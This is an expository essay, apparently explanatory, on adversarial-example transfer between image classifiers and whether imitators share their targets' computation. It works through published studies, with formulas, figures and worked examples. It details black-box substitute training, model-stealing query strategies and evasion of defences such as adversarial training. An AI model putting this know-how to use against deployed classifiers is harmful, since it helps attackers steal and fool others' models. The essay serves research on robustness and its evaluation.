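# Do transferred adversarial examples show that an imitator computes like its target?

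## Adversarial examples, imitation and the argument from transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. Adversarial examples made against one model often work against others too, which is called transfer. Attackers can therefore develop an attack on their own model before trying it on somebody else's. Transfer has also been used as evidence about what two models have in common. If an imitator, a model trained on the outputs of a target model, misclassifies the same adversarial examples as the target, this might be taken as evidence that it has learned the target's way of computing answers as well as the answers themselves. How strongly transfer supports that conclusion depends partly on how the attacks work and on what counts as a success.

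### Attacking a classifier

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the probability the model assigns to the true class y shrinks. To do this, the trainer computes how the loss changes with each weight. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel, which gives a list of numbers called the input gradient, ∇ₓL. A positive entry means brightening that pixel slightly would raise the loss.

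Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built an attack that needs the gradient only once, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here f is the classifier, x′ is the altered image, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero entry becomes brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss.

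Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. In an invented model, the score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels (the size of a handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test set), and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.05. Changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the score by about 0.005. Changing all 784 by that amount, each in the direction that raises the score, moves it by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Their attack changed each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same limit on changes, a neural network that sorted all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

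Networks are not exactly linear, however, and the best direction at x may be a poor one a little further on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps in place of a single large one:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₙ), y)) )

The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point and moves every pixel by a small step α. The clip operation then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. On a scale of 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used steps of size 1, and took twenty steps when ε was 16. Neither attack is certain to succeed, but they call every resulting image adversarial whether or not it fools a model, so a count of adversarial images can include failed attacks.

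Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and steps to lower the loss for t, which means replacing y with t and the plus sign with a minus. Kurakin and colleagues wanted targeted attacks because their photographs came from ImageNet, which has so many classes that an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another.

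### Imitators and independent models

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute these gradients directly. Security researchers call access to the weights white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and read the answers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way to attack a model without its weights. The attacker queries the target, trains a substitute to imitate its answers, and crafts adversarial examples against this imitator in the hope that they transfer to the target.

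Most people who train imitators have more innocent aims. In distillation, an engineer trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher, often because the student is smaller and needs less computation to run. The version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) uses the teacher's whole list of probabilities, softened by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a setting called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 for three classes give about 95%, 5% and under 1% at a temperature of 1, but 52%, 29% and 19% at a temperature of 5. The larger probabilities for the wrong answers make it much easier for the student to learn how the teacher ranks them. Some later versions of distillation also train the student to match the teacher's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

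An independent model does the same task as the target but was trained without the target's outputs. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) make the same distinction in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, calling imitators "surrogate" models and independent ones "reference" models. The two kinds of model differ in their training labels. If the target misclassifies a picture of a cat as a dog, the picture is labelled "dog" in the imitator's training set and "cat" in the independent model's. The two may have the same architecture and be about equally accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which is which.

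### Counting transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one model, the source, that also fool another. A pair of models can have more than one transfer rate, because the rate depends on which model is the source and on whether the count includes attacks that failed on the source. In the invented case below, an attacker starts from 100 images that the target and the imitator both classify correctly, and makes one attempt per image with each model as the source.

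| Direction | Attempts that fool the source | Of these, also fool the other model | Failed on the source but fool the other model | Rate over all 100 attempts | Rate over attempts that fooled the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator to target | 90 | 36 | 2 | 38% | 40% |
| Target to imitator | 40 | 24 | 3 | 27% | 60% |

Transfer looks stronger from imitator to target when measured over all attempts, but stronger from target to imitator when measured over only the attempts that fooled the source, although the models are the same. A third convention counts the attempts that fool both models and divides by all 100, which gives 36% and 24%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) rejects this convention because the figure depends on how well the attack did against the source, and divides by the successes on the source instead.

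Published figures follow several of these conventions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) count every attempt in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They attacked the image classifier ResNet-50 and tested the resulting examples on another, VGG-16. The iterated attack fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and VGG-16 only 36.5%. The one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6%, so at least 5.4% of its attempts fooled VGG-16 without fooling ResNet-50. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) count only images that both models classified correctly before the attack, and they average the two directions of transfer, which would turn the invented pair above into a single 32.5%. Such an average can hide a large difference between the directions. When Goodfellow and colleagues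 compared an ordinary network with one trained to resist attack, examples made on the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% in the other direction.

A stricter standard is same-mistake transfer, in which the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first. If the target repeats the imitator's wrong answer on 27 of the 36 shared failures in the table's first row, the same-mistake rate is 27 out of 90, or 30%. Another useful measure for imitators is excess transfer, which is the rate between the target and the imitator minus the rate between the target and a comparable independent model. If these rates are 40% and 30%, counted in the same way and in the same direction, the excess is 10 percentage points.

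### From shared mistakes to shared computation

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that an adversarial example made for one neural network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or different training images. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues asked why the second network so often picked the same wrong class. They made adversarial examples on a deep network and kept those that fooled it. A much simpler, nearly linear classifier gave the same wrong answer on 54.6% of these examples, and on 84.6% of the ones it also misclassified. They hypothesized that networks trained by the methods of the day all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. They reasoned that because this classifier's weights come out much the same whichever part of the data is used, the perturbations that fool it do too.

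Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then found transfer in several types of model besides neural networks. They trained five models of each type on separate batches of 10,000 MNIST digits, and tuned the attacks until nearly every attempt fooled the model it was made on. More than 94% of the examples transferred between logistic regression models, which are close to linear, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. The rates varied far more across models of different types. Neural networks misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples made on other types of model, while decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%.

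If shared failures come from something the models have in common, one can try to infer that common feature from the failures. Hwang and colleagues make this inference explicitly. They argue that similar models share vulnerabilities, so transfer between two models can measure how similar they are, and they used this measure to sort 69 ImageNet classifiers into groups. The same reasoning can be applied to an imitator and its target.

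1. The imitator and the target fail on the same adversarial examples. An attacker crafts the examples on one of the two and the other gets them wrong as well, often with the same wrong answer.
2. These inputs lie outside what the imitator was trained to match. Its training set held the target's answers to ordinary inputs, such as unaltered photographs. Nobody showed it the target's answers to photographs with a carefully aimed perturbation on top, so agreement there is something it got without being taught.
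3. Such agreement is unlikely unless both models use the same features. An image has many possible perturbations and, in a large collection, hundreds of possible wrong labels. Two models that relied on unrelated properties of the image would have little reason to fail on the same perturbation, and less to fail in the same way.
4. So the imitator and the target share computation, meaning the internal steps and representations that produce their answers, and not only a function, the mapping from inputs to answers.

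In this literature, "feature" can mean either a pattern in the inputs that helps to predict the label or a direction in a network's activations that stands for some property of the input. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the first sense to explain transfer between models trained to resist attack. It argues that such models come to rely on the same meaningful regions of an image, so a perturbation that disrupts those regions harms them all. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses the second sense and attributes transfer to similar arrangements of features inside the networks.

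If an imitator shares the target's computation, a security evaluator who has only the imitator can attack it to find the target's weak points, and a successful attack on one model suggests that related models are vulnerable too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to resist attack become sensitive to similar perturbations, even across architectures, so running several of them together gives less protection than it seems to. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested 60 detectors of faked images in 3,540 ordered pairs, counting only fakes that the attacked detector had caught before the attack. Under one of their two attacks, sharing the same basic architecture raised the transfer rate by 22.34 percentage points. Transfer rates averaged over all sources were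 low, at 7.21% and 19.52% for the two attacks. But an attacker able to pick the best source and attack for each image would have succeeded 64.48% of the time, even without any source that shared the target's architecture or had its full set of training fakes.

Owners who suspect copying reason in much the same way. In *IrisFP* (2026), the owner of a model crafts adversarial examples on it and keeps them secret as "fingerprints". The owner later sends them to a suspect model and declares it a copy if enough of its answers match the expected ones. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) argues that a minimal perturbation that changes a model's answer reveals where its boundary between classes lies, and that the exact boundary is specific to that model. The hard cases are an imitator distilled from scratch, which contains none of the owner's weights, and an independently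 trained competitor, which may fail on many of the same inputs. Lukas and colleagues therefore look for examples that transfer to imitators but not to independently trained models.

The conclusion would also matter to an agent that must decide whether another agent reasons as it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that AI agents can sustain cooperation in such games when each receives a single credible number measuring how much their policies differ. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar score, and six of the nine models tested went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Agents would still need a trustworthy source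 for the score. Kundu and colleagues list susceptibility to the same adversarial attacks as a known similarity between models from different companies, which makes transfer a natural candidate. But an agent that wrongly inferred shared reasoning from transfer could cooperate while the other defected, which is the worst outcome for the agent that cooperates.

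## Training a substitute from the target's answers

An attacker can train a useful imitator while knowing very little about the target. In *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave their attacker only the label that the target returned for each image, without the target's weights, training data or probabilities. They published a revised version in 2017 as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The figures are out of date as measurements of what attackers can do, but they still help in judging the argument from transfer, because the two versions give enough detail to see some of what the substitute had copied and what it had not.

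### From 100 images to 6,400 queries

An attacker can't copy a model's answers perfectly by asking about every possible image, because there are far too many. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ images to try. Papernot and colleagues therefore wanted a small set of images whose labels would show where the target switches from one class to another.

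1. Collect a small seed set S₀ of images of the right general kind, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute F. It need not match the target's, which the attacker does not know.
3. Send the images to the target and record the label Õ(x) that it gives to each image x.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on these labels.
5. Make one new image from each old one by moving every pixel a small step, in the direction that raises the substitute's output for the target's label. Add the new images to the set and go back to step 3.

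The fifth step has a compact formula:

S_{ρ+1} = { x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

Here ρ counts the rounds and λ is the step size. J_F is the substitute's Jacobian, a table of derivatives with a row for each class and a column for each pixel, and the square brackets select the row for the target's label. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.4 and 0.7, and the target labels it a 3. If brightening the first pixel would raise the substitute's output for 3 and brightening the second would lower it, the signs are +1 and −1. With λ = 0.1, the new image has brightness 0.5 and 0.6, and the attacker has the target label it. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the output changes fastest in the directions given by these signs, so the substitute needs more labels there.

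Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds become 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 images after six rounds. The attacker needs to query the target only once per image, so this takes 6,400 queries. Ten rounds would take 102,400. The published version reduces the ten-round total to 3,600 by keeping only 400 randomly chosen new images per round after the third. A second refinement reverses the direction of the step every few rounds. Used alone, it raised a deep substitute's agreement with a deep target on ordinary test digits from 78.01% to 89.28% after nine rounds.

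This procedure weakens a premise of the argument from transfer, that the imitator was never trained on the target's answers to perturbed images. Of the 6,400 images in the final set, only the 100 seeds are unaltered. The rest carry perturbations of the same kind as the fast gradient sign method produces, and an image that has been through all six steps may differ from its seed by as much as 0.6 in a single pixel. These perturbations raise the substitute's confidence in a label, whereas the attack lowers it, but the substitute has still been trained to match the target on many images perturbed using the sign of a gradient.

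### Digits, road signs and commercial services

For their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a start-up that trained classifiers for customers without revealing the architecture or weights. MetaMind's model was 94.97% accurate. They trained one substitute from 100 seeds taken from the MNIST test set and another from seeds they drew on a laptop trackpad. The first substitute reached 81.20% accuracy on test digits and the second 67.00%, both low for such an easy task. They then attacked each substitute with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the examples made on the first substitute and 78.72% of those made on the second, a difference of less than 6 percentage points, although the substitutes' accuracies differed by 14 points.

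The 2016 version contains a more extreme case. Its hand-drawn substitute got fewer than half of the test digits right, and its examples still did well against the target:

| Share misclassified by the target | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.30 | ε = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute with MNIST seeds | 13.64% | 14.86% | 50.28% | 73.67% | 84.24% | 92.16% |
| Substitute with hand-drawn seeds (2016 version) | 6.81% | 21.27% | 74.10% | 81.62% | 83.08% | 82.77% |

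At three of the six values of ε, attacks made with the worse imitator transferred to the target more often. This may be partly due to how the transfer rates were calculated. At ε = 0.25, the attack fooled the hand-drawn substitute on 51.32% of the images and the other substitute on 84.34%, and it is unclear from the 2016 version whether the transfer rates include images that failed to fool the substitute.

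Papernot and colleagues also trained a target of their own on German road signs in 43 classes, and it misclassified 64.24% of the altered images. They then turned to classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them on MNIST. This time they used two types of substitute, a deep network and logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class and has no hidden layers. At ε = 0.3 the targets misclassified the following shares of the examples:

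| Target | Substitute | After 800 queries | After 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 96.43% |
| Amazon | Deep network | 87.44% | 96.78% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 88.94% | 92.05% |
| Google | Deep network | 84.50% | 97.17% |

These rates are shares of all 10,000 test images, so they include the roughly 8% that each company's model would have got wrong anyway.

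Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which may be why the simpler substitute did so well against it. Papernot and colleagues could not find out what kind of model Google used. If it was a deep network, it was fooled almost nine times in ten by examples from a substitute with no hidden layers, and so no intermediate features to share. If it was something simpler, the result is weaker evidence that examples can transfer without shared features.

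Adversarial examples often transferred even when the substitute's architecture differed from the target's. In a further experiment on digits, Papernot and colleagues compared nine substitute architectures, one of them a copy of the target's. The copy transferred best, but transfer rates for the other eight still levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21% at large ε. Transfer fell most when they removed all the convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Those substitutes were also the least accurate, so accuracy gave some indication of transfer, but it was a poor guide to the amount.

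### Shared errors or general breakage

A change of 0.3 in every pixel is large for a small picture of a white digit on a black background, so some of the target's errors may come from the size of the change, regardless of its direction. Adding or subtracting 0.3 at random in each pixel and counting the errors would test this, but Papernot and colleagues report no such test on the target. They used Gaussian noise only to choose queries, and random signs only as a baseline for comparing gradients. It is therefore unknown how much of the 84.24% a random perturbation would have achieved.

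The target's errors give some reason to doubt that the transfer shows similar computation. As ε grew, MetaMind's model began to label nearly every image a 4 or an 8, except for the 0s, which it still classified correctly. At ε = 0.25, it labeled 89% of the 3s as 8s. Papernot and colleagues suggested that altered images might share properties with an 8, such as a large proportion of white pixels. If so, the target was responding to a crude change in the images, and its errors would be weak evidence that it shared any detailed boundary with the substitute. The published results also don't include how often the two models made the same mistake.

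Perturbation size cannot explain all of the transfer, though. At the same ε of 0.3, the deep substitute's transfer rate to Amazon's model rose by more than 9 percentage points between 800 and 6,400 queries. The perturbations were no larger, so the extra labels must have improved their direction. The differences in transfer rate between architectures must also come from direction. The experiments show that the substitutes learned something useful about which direction to perturb inputs in, but not how much of the transfer this accounts for.

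Papernot and colleagues also tried an attack that changes a few pixels a lot instead of changing all of them a little. Transfer again depended heavily on the amount of change. Averaged across substitutes, it was 14.70% when the attacker altered 7.14% of the pixels and 55.53% when the attacker altered 28.57%.

### Gradients the substitute did and did not copy

If the substitute had closely copied the target's computation, the two models should have similar input gradients, and an attack built on the substitute should work about as well as one built directly on the target. Papernot and colleagues tested two defences that break this link.

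The first defence, adversarial training, trains a digit classifier on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. With training examples at ε = 0.15 and attacks at ε = 0.3, examples made on the defended target fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples made on a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. With attacks at ε = 0.4, the figures were 43.29% and 71.25%. The second defence, defensive distillation, trains the classifier on softened probabilities. It resisted the direct attack but failed against examples made on a substitute at every temperature tested.

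Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. The defence flattens the target's gradients close to the training images without removing the wrong answers a little further out. The substitute has had no such training, so its gradients still point towards those wrong answers. In these experiments, then, the attack transferred well because the substitute had not reproduced the target's gradients, and a more faithful copy would have produced worse attacks. When Papernot and colleagues trained the target on adversarial examples at ε = 0.3, the masking no longer helped the attacker. The attack fooled the substitute 93.55% of the time and the target 1.31% of the time, although the substitute had learned from the target's labels as before.

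For undefended models they compared the gradients directly. At each pixel of each test digit, the gradient of the loss is either positive or negative. Let p be the share of images for which the substitute's gradient is positive at a given pixel, q the same share for the target, and r the share for which both are positive. If the two models' signs were unrelated, r would equal p × q. Papernot and colleagues added up the departures from this over all pixels, with N images:

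χ² = Σ (rN − pqN)² / (pqN)

The substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign patterns, which rules out chance. Agreement was greatest in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and increased with more rounds of queries. Substitutes whose adversarial examples transferred less well also agreed with the target on fewer pixels.

This is the paper's most direct evidence that the imitator resembles its target, but with many images even a modest resemblance can produce a very high score. If N is 10,000 and each model's signs are evenly split, a score of 61,403 means the two models agree at a typical pixel about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The substitute with the target's own architecture transferred best but had the lowest score, so the score is not a good measure of how useful a substitute will be to the attacker. A more serious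 problem is that random signs were the only baseline. Two digit classifiers trained independently would presumably both be sensitive to the centre of the image, so the experiment cannot show how much of the resemblance comes from the target's labels and how much from learning to classify digits.

### Why an inaccurate source can still transfer

Transfer is usually explained by the two models having similar boundaries between classes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a substitute that gets a third or more of the digits wrong. *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu, 2023) proposes a mathematical model in which transfer can happen even when the source is inaccurate.

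They start from a common assumption in machine learning, that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible images. Most settings of 784 pixels look like static, and only a few look like digits. For a task with two classes, +1 and −1, they write each classifier as a product whose sign is its answer:

f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x),  where φ(x) = (r − d(x, M)) / (r + d(x, M))

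The first factor, f_b, is positive if x is closer to the region the model has learned to classify as +1 and negative if x is closer to the other region. The second, φ, depends only on d(x, M), the distance from x to the surface M. It equals 1 on the surface, falls to 0 at a distance r, and is negative beyond that. An attacker who pushes an image further than r from the surface therefore reverses the sign of f, whichever class the model had assigned.

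Suppose that an image belongs to class +1, and that the target classifies it correctly but the source classifies it as −1. With r = 0.15, an attacker moves the image to a distance of 0.2 from the surface, where φ is about −0.14. If f_b stays at about 1 for the target and −1 for the source, the target's score drops from 1 to −0.14 and the source's rises from −1 to 0.14, so both predictions change. Chen and Liu prove more generally that if the source and the target have the same φ, and the classes are far enough apart that no permitted perturbation changes the sign of f_b, then every adversarial example of the source at a natural image in the regions it has learned transfers to the target, even if the source has learned the wrong label there.

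The two models in this example disagree both before and after the attack. Chen and Liu count any change of answer as a successful attack, so this one counts as a success on the source even though it corrects the source's answer. Transfer of this sort would not meet the same-mistake standard, and it does not show that the source has copied the target's classification.

The models do share φ, but the theorem assumes this instead of deriving it. Shared information about the shape of the data could count as a shared feature, so the theory does not rule out shared features as the cause of transfer. But both models could learn that shape from the images without one imitating the other, and the same proof would cover an independent model. Chen and Liu also show that the result depends on the choice of φ. In a variant where each model's φ follows the regions that model has learned, examples made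 at images well inside the data and within the source's learned regions do not transfer at all.

The proof is also weaker for real networks. When Chen and Liu approximate their classifiers with ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, they can prove only an upper limit on the product of the target's scores before and after the attack. The answer changes only if this product is negative, but the limit is slightly above zero (about 0.26 for an approximation error of 0.1). The proof therefore guarantees that the attack lowers the target's confidence, but not that it changes the target's answer.

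### Later ways of training substitutes

The original method's limits soon showed on harder tasks. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) noted that targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong answer, often fail to transfer, especially to models trained on large datasets such as ImageNet. In an earlier attack on the commercial classifier Clarifai, only 18% of targeted examples had transferred. Ilyas and colleagues' own attack used no substitute and instead estimated the target's gradient from its answers to many slightly noisy copies of the image. Against an ImageNet classifier, it succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries per image. When the classifier returned only its top label, the success rate was 90%, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

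*PRADA* (2018) improved the substitute and reports gains of 29 to 44 percentage points in transfer over earlier methods. In its experiments, labels were enough to train an accurate substitute, but training on the target's probabilities helped adversarial examples transfer. This is another sign that accuracy and transfer depend on different things.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviews 44 papers on copying image classifiers, in which attackers drew their queries from many sources. About half the papers used real images from an unrelated domain, and 27% used artificial ones, usually from a generative model. Papernot's idea is still used in adversarial augmentation, in which the attacker sends the target adversarial examples made on the current substitute and trains on the answers. A substitute trained this way has been trained on the target's answers to the same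 kind of input that a transfer test uses, so its agreement with the target on those inputs is even less surprising.

Recent methods focus largely on choosing or generating queries. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) concentrates queries in disputed regions, where each label does more to correct the substitute. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) trains several substitutes on the output of an image generator and replays earlier queries so that the substitutes do not forget them. According to *T2S* (2026), the usual choice is between a suitable stand-in dataset and generated images. The two standard attacks in *CREDIT* (2026) are distillation and random querying with unlabelled images, and neither needs the Jacobian.

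Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, compared old and new methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They limited changes to the images to ε = 8/255, about a tenth of the 0.3 used on MNIST. With 150,000 label-only queries, the 2016 method achieved an untargeted success rate of 10.76% under an iterated attack. Their own method reached 70.79% with labels alone and 98.68% when the target also returned probabilities. Wang and colleagues complain that the field has no standard way to evaluate transfer attacks, but this comparison at least used the same dataset and query budget throughout.

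Shi and colleagues had the image generator Stable Diffusion produce 200,000 pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and trained their substitute on these pictures before querying the target. The substitute was already 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 at that point, and it reached 87.86% after 200,000 queries. Most of its accuracy therefore didn't come from the target's answers, so if its adversarial examples transfer to the target, imitation may be only part of the reason.

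Shi and colleagues found that as the query budget rose from 10,000 to 200,000, the imitator's accuracy rose from 84.22% to 87.8% and attack success from 68.79% to 99.32%. They conclude that the two are positively correlated. During the first stage of training, however, attack success rose quickly for about five passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. They advise an attacker who cares most about transfer to stop training early, which leaves the imitator less accurate.

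Some researchers nonetheless treat successful attacks made with a substitute as a sign that it resembles the target more deeply. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* infers from its high attack success rates that its substitute's decision boundary is the most similar to the target's. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) goes further, describing querying as a way to align the substitute's internal representation with the target's.

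Experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues on ordinary images suggest more caution. They copied three CIFAR-10 classifiers under generous conditions, with 45,000 of the original training images and the target's own architecture. The substitutes gave the same answer as the target on 95% to 98% of the images it classified correctly, but on only 21% to 51% of those it got wrong. The lowest figure came from a substitute that started from weights trained on ImageNet and ended up more accurate than its target, at 96.67% against 93.61%. This substitute correctly classified about 71% of the images that the target got wrong.

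## Same answers, same function, same computation

An imitator can match its target on one set of inputs and not on another, as the copies made by Oliynyk and colleagues did, so it matters what "the same" means. Two models give the same answers if they agree on ordinary inputs. They have the same function if they agree on every possible input, including images that look like static. They share a computation if they reach their answers through the same internal steps and representations. Models that share a computation must have the same function, and models with the same function must give the same answers on ordinary inputs. But models can give the same answers on ordinary inputs without having the same function, and can have the same function without sharing a computation, as an example with two coordinates can show.

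### Four models and two data points

Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the data contain only the points (1, 1), in class +1, and (−1, −1), in class −1. The target answers with the sign of x₁. Two imitators are trained on the target's answers to these points. One learns to answer with the sign of x₂, and the other with the sign of x₁ + x₂. All three models classify both points correctly. The target's answers are not enough to determine which rule it uses, because x₁ and x₂ are equal at both points.

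An attacker may now change each coordinate by up to 1.5. This is a large change for such data, so suppose the true class depends on something that none of the models reads and that the attacker leaves alone. The attacker uses the fast gradient sign method, which moves only the coordinates that affect the attacked model's score. Starting from (1, 1), an attack on the target lowers x₁ to −0.5 and leaves x₂ where it is, while an attack on the sum model lowers both. The correct answer is +1 throughout:

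| Model | Original (1, 1) | Made on the target (−0.5, 1) | Made on the x₂ model (1, −0.5) | Made on the sum model (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: sign(x₁) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Imitator: sign(x₂) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Imitator: sign(x₁ + x₂) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The attack on the target fools neither imitator, while the attack on the sum model fools all three models. By symmetry, the same happens at (−1, −1). The transfer rate is therefore 0% from the target to the sum model and 100% in the other direction. The two models disagree at (−0.5, 1), but an attacker who had trained the sum model as a substitute would measure the 100% rate and might well conclude that it had learned the target's rule. The attack transfers because the sum model depends on both coordinates, so attacking it also changes the one the target depends on. Requiring both models to make the same mistake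 would not help here, because with two classes only one mistake is possible.

The rates also depend on the attack, even when the models stay the same. If the attacker instead picked at random from all the inputs within the budget that fool the source, 25% of the target's adversarial examples would fool the sum model, up from 0%, and 75% of the sum model's would fool the target, down from 100%.

A fourth model has two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and answers with the sign of h₁ + h₂. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁, so this model gives the same answer as the target on every input. It therefore shares every adversarial example with the target, whatever the attack and the budget. Yet neither hidden unit equals x₁. At (−0.5, 1), for example, their values are 0.5 and −1.5, while x₁ is −0.5.

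### Attacking the input and attacking the activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a general version of this. They write a network as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H activations and w is the list of weights that combines them into a score. A second network has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, meaning that it mixes the activations in a way that can be undone. The second network's score is

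(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two scores are equal for every x, so any perturbation of the input does exactly the same damage to both networks.

The result is different if the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activations instead of the input. The first network's score then changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If the target in the small example has two hidden units holding x₁ and x₂, and ignores the second, its activations at (1, 1) are (1, 1). Adding (−1.5, 0) lowers its score from 1 to −0.5, which makes its answer wrong. The fourth model's activations at the same point are (2, 0), and the same addition changes them to (0.5, 0). Their total is still positive, so the fourth model still answers correctly.

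To find out how much damage usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. If the attacker may add a perturbation of length at most ε, the best choice against the first network points along its weights: δ = εw/‖w‖. The damage to the second network, as a fraction of the damage to the first, is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version Qw. Because the rotation is random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of the arrow's H coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so that average must be 1/H. Positive and negative values of R are equally likely, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/H. Half the time, the perturbation moves the second network's score the wrong way for the attacker.

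With H = 512, R has a standard deviation of about 0.044 and an average size of √(2/(π × 512)), or about 0.035. A perturbation that lowered the first network's score by 10 would typically move the second's by about 0.35, up or down. The chance that R is 0.2 or more in either direction is less than 1 in 10,000. Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the harm as falling exponentially with H, but their formulas show this only for the chance of a large R. The average size of R falls with the square root of H, so halving it takes a layer four times as wide.

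Gupta and colleagues then looked for the same contrast in ten ResNet18 image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and differing only in random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They counted a transfer only if the second network also gave the chosen class. Input perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations worked on the attacked networks but far less well on the others, at every layer tested. Those at layer 1 occasionally transferred, and they think this may be because the networks' activations had not yet diverged as much. Neither attacking up to seven networks at once nor allowing larger perturbations improved transfer.

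The experiment does not directly test the theorem, which concerns identical functions, because these networks were independent models with similar functions. The perturbations were also large, with limits from 0.25 to 1.0 on the change to any one value. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the highest limit would have let the attacker replace the whole image. Still, as one would expect from the theorem, networks that had learned the same task from the same data shared weaknesses to input attacks without arranging their activations in the same way. Gupta and colleagues also found that perturbations of the activations transferred between fine-tuned versions of one language model, whose activations were still closely aligned.

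When an activation attack fails to transfer, however, the two networks may still be computing the same way. Suppose an engineer shuffles the neurons in a layer and rewires their connections to match. Hardly anyone would call this a new computation, but a perturbation meant for the seventh neuron now changes whichever neuron took its place. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning the models' representations restores transfer. This suggests that at least some of the failures came from how the activations were arranged, not from what they represented.

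### How different the insides can be

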